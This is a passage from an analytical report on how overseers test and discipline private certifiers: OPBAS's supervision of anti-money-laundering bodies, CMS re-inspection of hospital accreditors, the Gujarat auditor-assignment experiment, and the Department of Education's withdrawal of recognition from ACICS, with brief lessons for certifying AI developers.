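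It is hard to infer a trend from these numbers because OPBAS assesses different bodies each time and deliberately includes some that worry it. It also rewrote its sourcebook in January 2023 to set a higher standard. OPBAS's *Anti-Money Laundering Supervision by the Legal and Accountancy Professional Body Supervisors* (2024) compares bodies with their own earlier results, and only three of the nine had improved, all slightly. But the others may have slipped partly because the standard had risen. To tell whether self-regulators are improving, an overseer needs to keep at least some of its measures fixed, which OPBAS did not do.

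OPBAS also anonymises the ratings, labelling the bodies "PBS1", "PBS2" and so on, so readers cannot tell which are failing. The first body it censured by name was the Institute of Certified Bookkeepers, in 2025.

The professional bodies' record gives some support to the claim that oversight worked. They issued 60 fines in 2016–17, before OPBAS existed, 311 in 2020–21 and 240 in 2023–24. In 2023–24 they also carried out 4,220 inspections, either on site or by reviewing documents, equivalent to about a tenth of the firms they supervise. OPBAS thinks this compares favourably with other supervisors.

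However, the fines are often small. In 2023–24 the average was £12,073 in the legal sector and £1,892 in accountancy. The figures also do not show that laundering has fallen, and the Treasury admits it cannot precisely link any reduction to OPBAS's work. Members keep committing the same breaches, such as failing to assess their firm's exposure to laundering.

### Separate departments, same habits

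By the latest round, all six bodies had clearly separated supervision from advocacy. Yet OPBAS still found "member-centric" supervision at some of them, and a habit of "assisted compliance", in which the supervisor helps a firm fix a breach instead of penalising it. In extreme cases, a body gave a firm with no risk assessment a template to fill in.

Some bodies let members choose which client files an inspector would see. When one member had not provided proof of its checks on clients, its accountancy body asked for only about 1 per cent of the member's client risk assessments. The body then relied on the member's own declaration, with no clear evidence that it had followed up. Other firms got repeated chances to comply before their supervisor considered enforcement.

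Helping a small firm that has made an honest mistake is often sensible, and OPBAS accepts that assisted compliance has a place. A sole practitioner with a badly drafted policy, for example, may need advice more than a fine. But help, like the persuasion IPSO prefers, works best when firms believe a penalty could follow.

A lack of money may weaken supervision as much as a body's attitude does. In 2022/23 the bodies' annual spending on anti-money-laundering supervision ranged from £73 to more than £1,000 for each member supervised, and at least six of the 22 outsourced some or all of the work. Some of the outside inspectors did not fully know the policies of the body that had hired them. Such poor supervision could result from a shortage of money or skill even if a body has no wish to protect its members, although its leaders decide how much to spend.

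The FCA's *OPBAS identifies areas where anti-money laundering supervisors can improve* reports OPBAS's concern that the dual role of membership organisation and supervisor can still hinder effective action. This matters for recognition criteria because a body can move its supervisors into a separate department with an independent committee, and they may still think of the firms they inspect as members to be helped. The evidence for capture is stronger here than in most cases, because the accountancy bodies had said they were worried about losing members. But nobody has shown that members demanded leniency, and the worry dates from the first assessments.

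### The Treasury's choice

OPBAS helped make the argument for replacing the system it oversaw. In its 2023 report it wrote that its means of improving effectiveness often relied on "cooperation rather than compulsion", and that the lack of consistent results strengthened the case for reform. That summer the Treasury consulted on four options:

- "OPBAS+", which would keep the professional bodies and give OPBAS stronger powers, possibly including the power to make rules;
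- consolidation, which would leave only a few professional bodies supervising;
- a single public supervisor for lawyers, accountants, and trust and company service providers, the firms that set up and administer companies for clients;
- a single public supervisor for every sector, including banks and casinos.

The Treasury received 95 responses and found that preferences largely followed respondents' sectors. Lawyers and accountants tended to prefer OPBAS+, which would build on five years of improvement without the risks of a new system. Financial firms, public bodies and civil society groups mostly wanted a single public supervisor for the professions, because they thought OPBAS+ would not go far enough. *Damning report proves that urgent AML supervisory reform is critical*, a response to OPBAS's 2024 report, quotes Susan Hawley of Spotlight on Corruption as saying that leaving professional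 bodies to police the money laundering rules "isn't working".

HM Treasury's *Reform of the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Supervision Regime* (2025) announced that the FCA would become the single supervisor for the professions. The Treasury argued that having 23 supervisors, the professional bodies plus HMRC, inevitably made supervision inconsistent and made it harder to work with the police. It said a single supervisor could direct its resources to the riskiest of some 60,000 firms. It also said that public supervisors had a strong record of imposing penalties that deter, and that fighting crime was ultimately the state's job.

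The professions' objections have since turned to how the new system will work. Mondaq's *AML/CTF Supervision Reform* describes fears that the FCA and a professional body could both investigate and punish a firm for the same breach. The FCA will also test whether those who own and run firms are "fit and proper", although the SRA already vets solicitors' character. Firms may also have to pay the FCA without any reduction in their existing fees.

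Lawyers have a further worry, because they sometimes act for clients against the state. In *Square Pegs, Round Holes*, the solicitor Binns (2026) warns that the FCA may at times pursue the government's agenda. He also doubts that its data-led methods, developed for banks, suit legal work, where evidence of risk is harder to quantify. But he concedes that such arguments failed partly because the SRA's performance was difficult to defend.

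Ministers introduced the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which provides for the transfer to the FCA, in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026. It passed the Lords, and on 10 November MPs gave it a second reading, their first vote on its principles. RUSI expects it to become law but argues that on its own it "will only change a letterhead", because later regulations will settle much of the detail. Mondaq's *FCA AML Supervision Reform* reports that the FCA expects to start taking over firms in late 2028 and to finish around 2030. OPBAS will oversee the professional bodies until then, after which it will close.

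### Failure, or the evidence for a replacement

OPBAS fell short of making the professional bodies effective. It quickly got them to write better rules, but enforcement was still weak after eight years. It was also slow to use its powers. It had issued directions to five bodies by 2022 and issued a few more later, but it did not censure a body until 2025. After seven years without a censure, a body could reasonably expect OPBAS to respond to its failings with another action plan.

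But the government abandoned the arrangement before testing a stronger version, OPBAS+, so nobody knows whether that would have worked. The professions can also point out that their supervision was finally improving. In March 2026, five months after the Treasury's decision, the FCA said that the bodies were more effective than at any time since 2018.

OPBAS was more successful at finding evidence of poor supervision. In 2017 a professional body could complain that nobody had produced any. By 2025 the Treasury had reports, based on the bodies' own files, that recorded faults in the system the professions were defending. The press panel never produced comparable evidence about IPSO because it could not see IPSO's files.

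Still, the evidence for the Treasury's decision is weaker than it might seem. The Treasury relied heavily on the number of supervisors, an argument that would apply even if all 22 bodies did good work. OPBAS is also part of the FCA, which is taking over the work that OPBAS criticised. Nothing suggests that OPBAS marked the bodies down to benefit the FCA, and its favourable findings in 2026 suggest that it did not, but the question would not arise if the overseer were fully separate.

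OPBAS never rated the public supervisors, because its remit covers only professional bodies. Some accountants asked for it to oversee HMRC as well, since HMRC supervises many of their competitors. OPBAS's ratings can show that self-regulators fell short of the sourcebook, but not that the FCA would do better. Rating the FCA's supervision of lawyers and accountants on the same four-point scale would test that, but OPBAS will close once the FCA has taken over.

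## Re-inspection as a test of certifiers in American hospitals and Gujarat factories

OPBAS judged the professional bodies mostly from their files. Re-inspection tests a certifier more directly. A second inspector examines a firm that the certifier has just examined, and an overseer compares the findings. The American government has long done this in hospitals. Four economists did it in factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, after using a lottery to decide which factories could still choose and pay their own inspector.

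### How a private inspection admits a hospital to Medicare

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly serves people over 65, pays only hospitals that meet its "conditions of participation", which are minimum standards on matters such as nursing, infection control, patients' rights and building safety. To show that it meets them, a hospital can either have a state agency inspect it or pay a private accreditor, a type of certifier, to do so. If the accreditor passes the hospital, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, "deems" it to have met the conditions. In fiscal year 2015 about 3,500 hospitals, 89 per cent of the total, used a private accreditor.

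The Joint Commission, a private non-profit, is the dominant hospital accreditor and had three competitors in 2021. CMS oversees the accreditors. Before it approves an accreditor's programme, it checks that the standards at least match Medicare's, and it reviews the accreditor's inspection methods, staff and finances. Approved accreditors visit unannounced and can accredit a hospital for up to three years. They charge hospitals for this, and a hospital that finds one accreditor too strict can try another.

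Until 2020, CMS scored accreditors on how promptly and accurately they reported to it, including whether they kept a shared database up to date. Between 2017 and 2019 their average scores on the main measures ranged from 85 to 99 per cent. CMS admits in its *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) that these measures were administrative and did not assess how well accreditors inspected. High marks for procedure were therefore little guide to results, as in OPBAS's early reports.

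### The disparity rate

In 1972 Congress required the agency that is now CMS to check the Joint Commission's hospital inspections and report the results every year. The duty now covers every accreditor. CMS chooses a sample of accredited hospitals, and a state team fully inspects each one within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, without knowing what the accreditor found.

CMS then looks at each serious problem the state team found, which it calls a condition-level deficiency. The accreditor gets credit if it noted a comparable problem, even if it classed the problem as minor. If it missed even one of the serious problems, its whole inspection counts as disparate. The disparity rate is

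disparity rate = *M* ÷ *N*

where *N* is the number of facilities re-inspected and *M* is the number where the accreditor missed at least one serious deficiency. The federal regulation, in a copy posted by CustomsMobile, gives an example. State teams re-inspect 200 facilities and find serious deficiencies at 60, and the accreditor had reported comparable problems at only 22 of those. The rate is (60 − 22) ÷ 200, or 19 per cent.

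The denominator includes facilities where the state team found nothing seriously wrong, so the rate depends on both how common serious problems are and how many the accreditor misses. This table shows the figures for fiscal year 2019. The last row is calculated from CMS's counts.

| | Hospitals | Surgery centres | Home health agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities re-inspected | 99 | 67 | 84 |
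| State found a serious deficiency | 48 | 26 | 8 |
| Accreditor missed at least one | 42 | 23 | 7 |
| Disparity rate | 42% | 34% | 8% |
| Missed, as share of facilities with a serious deficiency | 88% | 88% | 88% |

The disparity rate for home health agencies was one-fifth of the rate for hospitals because the agencies treat patients at home, so they have no building that could fail a fire inspection. When a state team found a serious problem, accreditors had missed at least part of it equally often in home health agencies and hospitals.

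The hospital rate has been high for years. It was 46 per cent in fiscal year 2016, up from 38 and 39 per cent in earlier years, according to Plunkett's *Increased CMS Oversight Puts Pressure on AOs to Spot Problems*. Health Facilities Management's *CMS to restart its validation redesign pilot for 2022* reports a rate of 42 per cent in 2019, down "5%" from the year before, which implies about 47 per cent in 2018 if the magazine means percentage points, as CMS usually does. In the first five months of fiscal year 2020 the rate was 45 per cent, based on only 40 hospitals. The pandemic then stopped re-inspections, and CMS did none in 2021.

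GAO's *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004) provides a rough comparison with an earlier period. Between 2000 and 2002, state teams re-inspected 500 hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and found deficiencies at 157. The Commission had not identified most of those hospitals as deficient, which puts the disparity rate between 16 and 31 per cent. The rate has risen since, but this doesn't show that accreditors got worse, because state teams also found serious deficiencies at a larger share of hospitals, 48 per cent in 2019 compared with 31 per cent in the earlier study.

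### What the accreditors missed

Many of the missed problems concerned fire safety, such as gaps in smoke barriers, faulty sprinklers and obstructed exits. In 2019 and early 2020, state teams cited hospitals 165 times over sprinklers, and accreditors had missed 53 of these faults. Judging by CMS's figures, accreditors missed roughly 35 per cent of all the fire-safety faults that state teams cited. That is poor, but much better than 88 per cent. The gap is partly due to the all-or-nothing rule, which gives an accreditor no credit for finding four serious problems out of five.

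The missed problems were not limited to fire safety. In 2019 the Joint Commission missed a serious health and safety problem at 31 per cent of the hospitals re-inspected and a serious problem with the building at 23 per cent.

State teams also visit accredited hospitals to investigate complaints, and on these visits they find different faults than on re-inspections. Of the 1,210 serious deficiencies they cited on complaint visits between 2019 and 2021, 388 concerned patients' rights, 206 nursing and 144 infection control. The difference is probably because patients notice when a nurse doesn't come but can't see a hole in a smoke barrier above the ceiling. An overseer that relied on complaints, as IPSO does, would miss much of what re-inspection finds.

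### Two inspections, weeks apart

Accreditors can object that the hospital may have changed between the two teams' visits, which were up to 60 days apart. A ward may have lost experienced nurses, or a builder may have drilled through a fire wall. CMS accepts that such changes make it hard to compare the results accurately, and it warns that a high rate does not necessarily mean that an accreditor performed badly.

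The objection that conditions may change between inspections is fair for staffing and record keeping, which can change in a week, but weaker for buildings. Sprinkler systems, for example, rarely change in two months. The regulation also counts a deficiency only if it is reasonable to conclude that it was present when the accreditor visited. Hospitals also have time to fix what the accreditor pointed out before the second team arrives, which should shorten that team's list of deficiencies.

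Chance is a more serious difficulty, because two good teams could disagree even if they inspected on the same day. Suppose a hospital has three serious deficiencies, and each team has a 70 per cent chance of finding any one of them. The chance that the first team misses a given deficiency and the second finds it is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 per cent. The chance that this happens for at least one of the three is 1 − 0.79³, or about 51 per cent. About half of such hospitals would therefore count against the first team, even though it was as good as the second.

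Chance of this kind could explain a large part of the disparity rate, though it would produce an 88 per cent failure rate at hospitals with serious problems only if inspectors were quite careless or the lists of faults were very long. CMS could measure the effect by sending two state teams to some hospitals, one after the other, and calculating how often the first team "missed" something the second found. It could also count the serious problems that accreditors found and state teams did not, which the disparity rate leaves out.

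Even a perfect measure of what accreditors miss would not show why they miss it. Accreditors may go easy on hospitals because hospitals pay them, but they may also lack fire-safety expertise or spend too little time on site. Any of these would produce a high disparity rate. Every hospital in the sample had paid its accreditor, so CMS cannot compare them with hospitals that had not.

### Watching the inspectors

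CMS has been moving away from re-inspection. In October 2018 it announced a pilot of a simpler process meant to reduce duplication and the burden on hospitals, according to the American Hospital Association's *CMS posts compliance survey data, tests streamlined validation process* (2018). In the pilot, state inspectors accompany the accreditor's team and score its work instead of inspecting the hospital again. CMS ran 24 or 30 of these visits in fiscal year 2019 (its report gives both numbers), paused the pilot in August 2019 and resumed it in 2024. CMS describes the re-inspections of 2019 and early 2020 as the last traditional ones.

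Watching the accreditor at work avoids the 60-day gap and can show why a team misses things, but inspectors who know that their overseer is watching will probably be more thorough than usual. For example, re-inspection found that the Joint Commission's programme for psychiatric hospitals had missed something serious at 9 of 20 hospitals in 2019 and at all five in early 2020. In 2022 CMS reviewed the same programme, partly by observing one inspection near Washington, and found "only minimal areas of concern". The programme may have improved, and five hospitals is a tiny sample, but an overseer relying only on the observed inspection would have had little reason to worry.

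The consequences of a bad re-inspection fall mainly on the hospital. CMS suspends the hospital's deemed status, puts it under state supervision until it corrects the problem, and can eventually remove it from Medicare. The accreditor has to produce an action plan. CMS is stricter with accreditors of clinical laboratories, and must reconsider whether an accreditor still qualifies if its disparity rate is 20 per cent or more.

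### The rule on consulting

Some accreditors also sell advice to the facilities they accredit. An accreditor that has charged a hospital for help meeting the standards has a conflict of interest if its inspectors then find that the hospital falls short. American auditors who sold consulting to the companies they audited before 2002 had a similar conflict.

CMS proposed new rules in 2024. It was concerned about accreditors' paid consulting, inconsistent inspections, and facilities that kept their accreditation after Medicare had expelled them, according to Credentialing Resource Center's *CMS issues final rule to enhance AO oversight*. The final rule appeared in the Federal Register on 16 June 2026. It covers nine accreditors and the more than 9,000 providers they inspect, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation facilities, limits fee-based consulting*. It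 restricts paid consulting, makes accreditors disclose conflicts of interest every year, and requires their inspectors to take CMS training, according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *CMS Administrator Dr. Mehmet Oz*.

These restrictions address the consulting fee but leave the larger conflict of interest in place, because hospitals still choose their accreditor and pay it for the inspection.

### Factories that hired their own auditors

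Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when the inspected firm no longer chooses or pays its auditor. They worked for two years with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state's environmental regulator, which oversees about 20,000 plants.

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent its report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

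The scheme had good safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The Board could revoke an auditor's certificate for a false report, and could cut off water and electricity to a plant that submitted no audit.

Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, and the low prices supported their account. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors could not have taken all the required samples. The Board hardly used the reports because it didn't trust them, and industry had gone to court to abolish the audits on the ground that the Board ignored them.

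### The experiment

The trial covered every small or medium-sized plant that qualified for a private audit around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. There were 473, mostly textile factories. A lottery put 233 into the reformed system and left 240 with the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
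- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover a real audit and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when they would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

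Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also made unannounced back-checks at a sample of ordinary plants, which let the researchers compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution under both systems. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again at every plant they could reach, 408 in all.

### What happened to the reports

Under the ordinary system, auditors routinely invented good results. The clearest example is particulate matter, the soot and dust from factory boilers, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of readings were within the limit, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent were above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73 per cent fell in a narrow band just below the limit, where a plant looks compliant but not suspiciously clean. Only 19 per cent of the back-check readings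 fell in that band.

The back-checks found that the true readings did not cluster just below the limit. This rules out the possibility that honest auditors reported the cluster because plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or because industry had persuaded the government to set a limit plants could barely meet.

The next table covers all the pollutants, with percentages calculated from the study's estimates.

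| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent but did not end them. For particulate matter, 39 per cent of the auditors' readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the back-checks.

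Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants assigned to them by lottery than at plants that had hired them. The same firms reported differently depending on who had chosen and paid them, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

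### What happened to the pollution

Plants in the reformed system also became cleaner, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than at ordinary plants. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic pollution in water, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants that discharged without further treatment. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations in that measure would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

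Even so, the share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Plants slightly over the limit had little reason to cut pollution, since an honest report was unlikely to bring a severe penalty. The Board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was less than 50 per cent over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

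The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. It depends partly on a few ordinary plants with extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings are genuine because those plants had long records of violations. They put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 a plant and the benefit at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

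### Capture with a comparison group

The Gujarat experiment gives better evidence of capture than any of the earlier cases. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, the legal limits give a definite measure of the public interest, and the back-checks measure how far the auditors' reports departed from it. The lottery shows that the arrangement between plants and auditors caused most of the departure. Press regulation and money-laundering supervision offer no such comparison, because nobody ran the same regulator under two systems at once.

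Timing cannot explain why false reports were so much rarer under one of the Gujarat systems than the other. Days passed between an audit and its back-check there too, and emissions vary from day to day, but this was true under both systems, and factories were assigned to them by lottery.

The trial's findings concern the auditors, not the Board, which regularly punished the worst polluters when it had evidence against them. The findings also don't show how often plants explicitly asked for false reports. Auditors could have worked out for themselves that lenient auditors get more business.

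Some psychologists argue that auditors who work closely with a client cannot remain impartial, however hard they try. That would be a form of cultural capture, which changing how auditors are paid might not fix. In Gujarat, most of the bias disappeared when the incentives changed, so the bias there was mainly financial. The result may not carry over to professions where people spend whole careers among their clients.

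### Four changes at once

The trial cannot show which part of the reform produced the results, because every plant in the reformed system received all the parts together. Duflo and colleagues say their sample was too small to test each part separately, and they expected the parts to depend on one another. If a central fund pays auditors but plants still choose them, auditors still gain from a reputation for leniency. If a lottery assigns auditors but nobody checks their readings, they can collect the fee without doing the work, or take a bribe.

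The evidence on two of the parts, pay for accuracy and back-checks, is weaker. Pollution readings in auditors' reports jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, with no such jump at ordinary plants. Another change at that time could explain the jump, but there was no obvious one. There were also tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at ordinary plants soon after a back-check at another ordinary plant.

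A government that copied only one part of the new system, such as the central fund, might not get the same results. The trial was also too short to show whether auditors would find ways around the system. The researchers mention that back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors.

### A market with few firms

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, which made it easy to assign auditors by lottery. Proposals to stop AI developers choosing their certifiers would apply the idea to far fewer firms. Duflo and colleagues suggest that each assignment should probably last more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments also give the two sides more time to become friendly. If there are only three or four certifiers, even a lottery will soon pair a firm with each of them again, which brings back the risk that comes with repeated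 meetings.

The researchers doubt that concern for its reputation is enough to keep a large, well-known certifier honest, even though it has more to lose from a scandal than one of 40 small ones. They base this doubt on the recent American record, and Arthur Andersen is an obvious counterexample. This weakens the argument that a concentrated market might need less reform.

Central payment does not depend on the number of firms. But if a few large companies supply most of the money, each has more influence over the size of the fund than a textile plant in Surat would. The American accounting firms used such influence to negotiate a cap on the Public Oversight Board's budget.

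Back-checks would need a different design with only six firms. Re-inspecting 20 per cent of them would mean about one a year, so an overseer would do better to re-inspect all six, which would be affordable if the firms were large. Even then, it would have too few results to calculate a reliable error rate. CMS doesn't publish a disparity rate based on fewer than five inspections, and its rates for small accreditors fluctuate widely. The overseer would have to examine each disagreement and decide who was right.

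Re-inspection is simple when inspectors are measuring the soot from a chimney, because both can use the same instrument at the same spot. It is harder when the standard requires judgement, as many hospital standards do. Two honest inspectors may disagree, so a lenient certifier can always claim that its leniency was an honest difference of opinion.

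## Withdrawing recognition from an American college accreditor

American colleges, like American hospitals, pay private accreditors whose approval gives them access to federal money. The Department of Education recognises these accreditors. It withdrew recognition, the most severe sanction a recogniser has, from the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) in 2016, restored it in 2018, and withdrew it for good in 2022.

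### How accreditation opens federal student aid

Title IV of the Higher Education Act of 1965 provides federal grants and loans to help students pay for college. To take part, a college needs accreditation from an agency that the Department recognises as a reliable authority on educational quality, as Hegji (2014), in *An Overview of Accreditation of Higher Education in the United States*, explains. The government chose to rely on accreditors instead of building an inspection system of its own, according to CHEA's *Recognition accrediting organizations*. (CHEA, the Council for Higher Education Accreditation, is an association that promotes accreditation.)

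Accreditors are non-profit organisations that collect membership dues from the colleges they judge, according to WVPE's *Trump proposed a 'secret weapon' to police colleges* (2026). They review a college's teaching, staff, buildings and finances. Federal law lists subjects they must assess but lets them decide what counts as good enough. For example, the National Accrediting Commission of Career Arts and Sciences (NACCAS) sets benchmarks of 50 per cent for graduation, 60 per cent for finding work and 70 per cent for passing licensing exams. An accreditor that cuts off a member's aid risks losing that member's dues.

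The Department of Education reviews each recognised accreditor at least every five years. Its staff compare the accreditor with published criteria and make a recommendation. The National Advisory Committee on Institutional Quality and Integrity (NACIQI), a standing committee created by statute, then holds a hearing and makes its own recommendation. NACIQI's evidence is mainly the staff report, public comments and the accreditor's answers. A senior official decides within 90 days of the meeting. The accreditor has 30 days to appeal to the Secretary, who has no deadline for deciding the appeal, according to *Accreditor federal recognition process steps*.

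Unlike the Press Recognition Panel's board, NACIQI can only advise. Officials who serve the president make the decision and hear any appeal. NACIQI may still have more influence than its formal role suggests. Ithaka S+R's *Beyond Standards*, which drew on interviews with committee members and heads of accreditors, describes less formal ways the committee affects what accreditors do.

Some of the criteria are vague. A NACIQI (2023) subcommittee warned that the Department might struggle to enforce a requirement such as fairness without examples of violations. One of its examples was a complaints policy that leads an accreditor to reject the vast majority of complaints. IPSO, which investigates few of the complaints it receives, might have had trouble meeting a fairness requirement read that way.

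### Corinthian, ITT and the first withdrawal

ACICS once accredited hundreds of colleges, including the for-profit chains Corinthian Colleges and ITT Technical Institute. Corinthian collapsed in 2015 and ITT in 2016, after federal investigations found that they had misled students. Both had kept their accreditation despite widespread findings of fraud and very low graduation rates, according to BestColleges' *Education Dept. Drops Embattled College Accreditor ACICS*.

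ACICS depended on dues from colleges like these, so it had a financial reason to be lenient. But an accreditor with too few competent staff might have missed the same problems. Department staff later criticised ACICS's administrative capability as well as its monitoring of colleges. Nobody ran a trial like the one in Gujarat, which could have distinguished between the two explanations.

On 22 September 2016 the Department's senior official announced that ACICS would lose recognition, according to Cooley's *ED Senior Department Official Terminates Federal Recognition of ACICS* (2016). ACICS appealed, and Secretary John King rejected the appeal on 12 December. The Department gave ACICS's colleges eighteen months, until 12 June 2018, to find another accreditor.

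ACICS sued, and on 23 March 2018 the federal judge Reggie Walton ruled that the Department had broken the law by ignoring evidence. The Department had asked ACICS for more information, then decided the case without considering the material, which ran to more than 36,000 pages according to Cooley's *ACICS recognition reinstated* (2018). Much of it concerned ACICS's standards for "problem schools", as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Dept of Education restores recognition status of college accrediting organization* (2018) reports. The Department had also overlooked evidence of how ACICS checked colleges' claims about their graduates' jobs. Walton sent the case back for reconsideration but did not rule on whether ACICS deserved recognition.

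Eleven days later the new Secretary, Betsy DeVos, restored ACICS's recognition and backdated it to December 2016. The Department reasoned that the ruling left no final decision in force, according to an announcement reposted as *Following Court Ruling, DeVos Orders Further Review of 2016 ACICS Petition* (2018). Student Defense, a legal group that campaigns for students, pointed out in *Additional Evidence Submitted by ACICS to ED by May 30, 2018* that Walton had returned the 2016 decision without cancelling it. On that view, DeVos could have reconsidered the evidence while ACICS remained unrecognised. The court required the Department to look again, but DeVos chose to restore recognition in the meantime.

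### The second withdrawal

In January 2021 Department staff recommended withdrawing recognition from ACICS in four reports, according to Bloomberg Government's *Accreditor of Defunct Colleges Draws Closer to Biden Termination*. The staff found that ACICS did not adequately monitor whether its colleges met its standards and lacked the administrative capability to do its job. NACIQI also recommended withdrawal. Student Defense (2022) said that ACICS had accredited a school that did not exist.

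That June, Deputy Under Secretary Jordan Matsudaira decided to end ACICS's recognition, citing systemic failures. ACICS appealed, which suspended the decision for 14 months. On 19 August 2022, Deputy Secretary Cindy Marten rejected the appeal and wrote that ACICS's continuing failure to comply fully with one criterion was enough to justify withdrawal.

By then ACICS accredited 27 colleges with 3,800 students, according to the Department's figures in Ferguson (2022). ACICS counted 44 institutions with 67 campuses, perhaps because it included colleges that took no federal aid. In September ACICS (2022) announced that it would dissolve and not challenge the decision.

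### What withdrawal costs other people

According to Inside Higher Ed's *Education Department terminates ACICS in final decision* (2022), Under Secretary James Kvaal said the decision did not indicate poor quality or misconduct at the 27 colleges. But they would lose federal funding unless they found another accreditor within 18 months. Until they found one, they could enrol only students who could finish within those 18 months, which ruled out new students on two-year courses.

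Each college also had to plan how current students would finish their studies if it closed, stop adding programmes that qualified for aid, and post a financial guarantee to protect taxpayers. India Education Diary lists these conditions in what appears to be a copy of the Department's announcement.

The loss of recognition affected more than federal aid. Foreign students on English-language courses needed an accredited college for their visas, and foreign science and engineering graduates needed one to extend their permission to work, according to Goldblum & Pollins' *ACICS Loss of Recognition as Accreditor May Affect Certain F-1 Students* (2022). The U.S. Department of Education's *Letter to accrediting and authorizing agencies* (2022) alerted states and licensing bodies that the loss could affect their own decisions, since some of them also relied on accreditation.

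Nearly six years passed between the Department's first decision to withdraw recognition from ACICS and its last. Part of the delay came from the 18-month grace periods, which were meant to protect colleges and students, and the rest came from the lawsuit, the restoration of recognition and the appeal. The delay gave most colleges time to leave ACICS, but new students kept enrolling at colleges whose accreditor the Department had already judged unfit once. Even in August 2022, only three of the 27 remaining colleges were seeking another accreditor, according to Kvaal. Some may have expected ACICS to survive, as it had in 2018.

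Removing an accreditor with 27 colleges was much easier than removing one with hundreds. The Department tried to remove one with hundreds in 2016, but the attempt failed in court because officials had not considered the evidence. The episode therefore doesn't show that a government could permanently remove an accreditor that much of an industry still needed.

In October 2026 the Department imposed a milder sanction on two large accreditors of vocational colleges, NACCAS and the Council on Occupational Education (COE). They may keep accrediting existing members but cannot take on new colleges for 12 months. About 300 applications to NACCAS are on hold. Both accreditors must certify every month that they are obeying the limits, and a missed certification is grounds for ending recognition immediately, according to Duane Morris' *Department Of Education Tightens Oversight Of Three Large Accrediting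 Agencies* (2026).

This is close to the graduated penalty that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. It pressures the accreditor by stopping its growth, while students at its existing colleges keep their aid. It still hurts colleges that have applied and done nothing wrong, although they can apply to another accreditor.

### Was ACICS treated more harshly than its peers?

ACICS said it substantially complied with "any objective, consistent, and reasonable interpretation" of the criteria. In its appeal, it called the 2021 decision "riddled with procedural defects and tainted by prejudicial politicization". Steve Gunderson, who headed the trade group for career colleges, had said after the 2018 ruling that his side had only ever asked for "due process and fairness", Inside Higher Ed reported.

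The 2026 decisions give this defence some support. COE fell short on 21 criteria and NACCAS on 17, and both got a year to improve. A third accreditor, the Accrediting Commission of Career Schools and Colleges, fell short on 10 and could go on accepting new colleges while it fixed the problems. Marten had held that falling short on one criterion was enough to remove ACICS. The Department could also have given ACICS up to 12 months to comply in 2016, and an official reconsidered whether to do so in 2018.

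But the number of failures is a poor measure of how serious they were. By 2022 ACICS had also had several years to comply, and different officials decided the later cases. A fairer comparison would use the same measure of performance for every accreditor. If the Department had re-inspected a sample of each accreditor's colleges, as Medicare's overseer did with hospitals, it could have shown whether ACICS missed more problems than its rivals.

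### A new government and new criteria

The Obama administration withdrew ACICS's recognition, the first Trump administration restored it, and the Biden administration withdrew it again. This pattern does not prove that politics decided the case, because a court ordered the 2018 review and staff had recommended the final withdrawal. But an accreditor facing withdrawal could reasonably hope that the next election would lead to a more favorable decision.

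During his 2023 campaign, Donald Trump called accreditation his "secret weapon" for taking colleges back from "the radical left" and promised to fire "radical-left accreditors". On 23 April 2025 he signed an executive order telling the Department of Education to overhaul the system. The next month the Department scrapped its detailed review of colleges that wanted to change accreditors and resumed considering applications from new ones, according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *Department of Education Relaxes Accreditation Change Rules, Raising Quality Concerns*.

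The Department published its final rule on 30 October 2026, to take effect on 1 July 2027. One part pushes accreditors to give more weight to results such as graduation rates and earnings, an aim that would fit easily into any administration's programme. Emily Rounds of Third Way, a centre-left think tank, told the public radio network NPR that this had some support in both parties.

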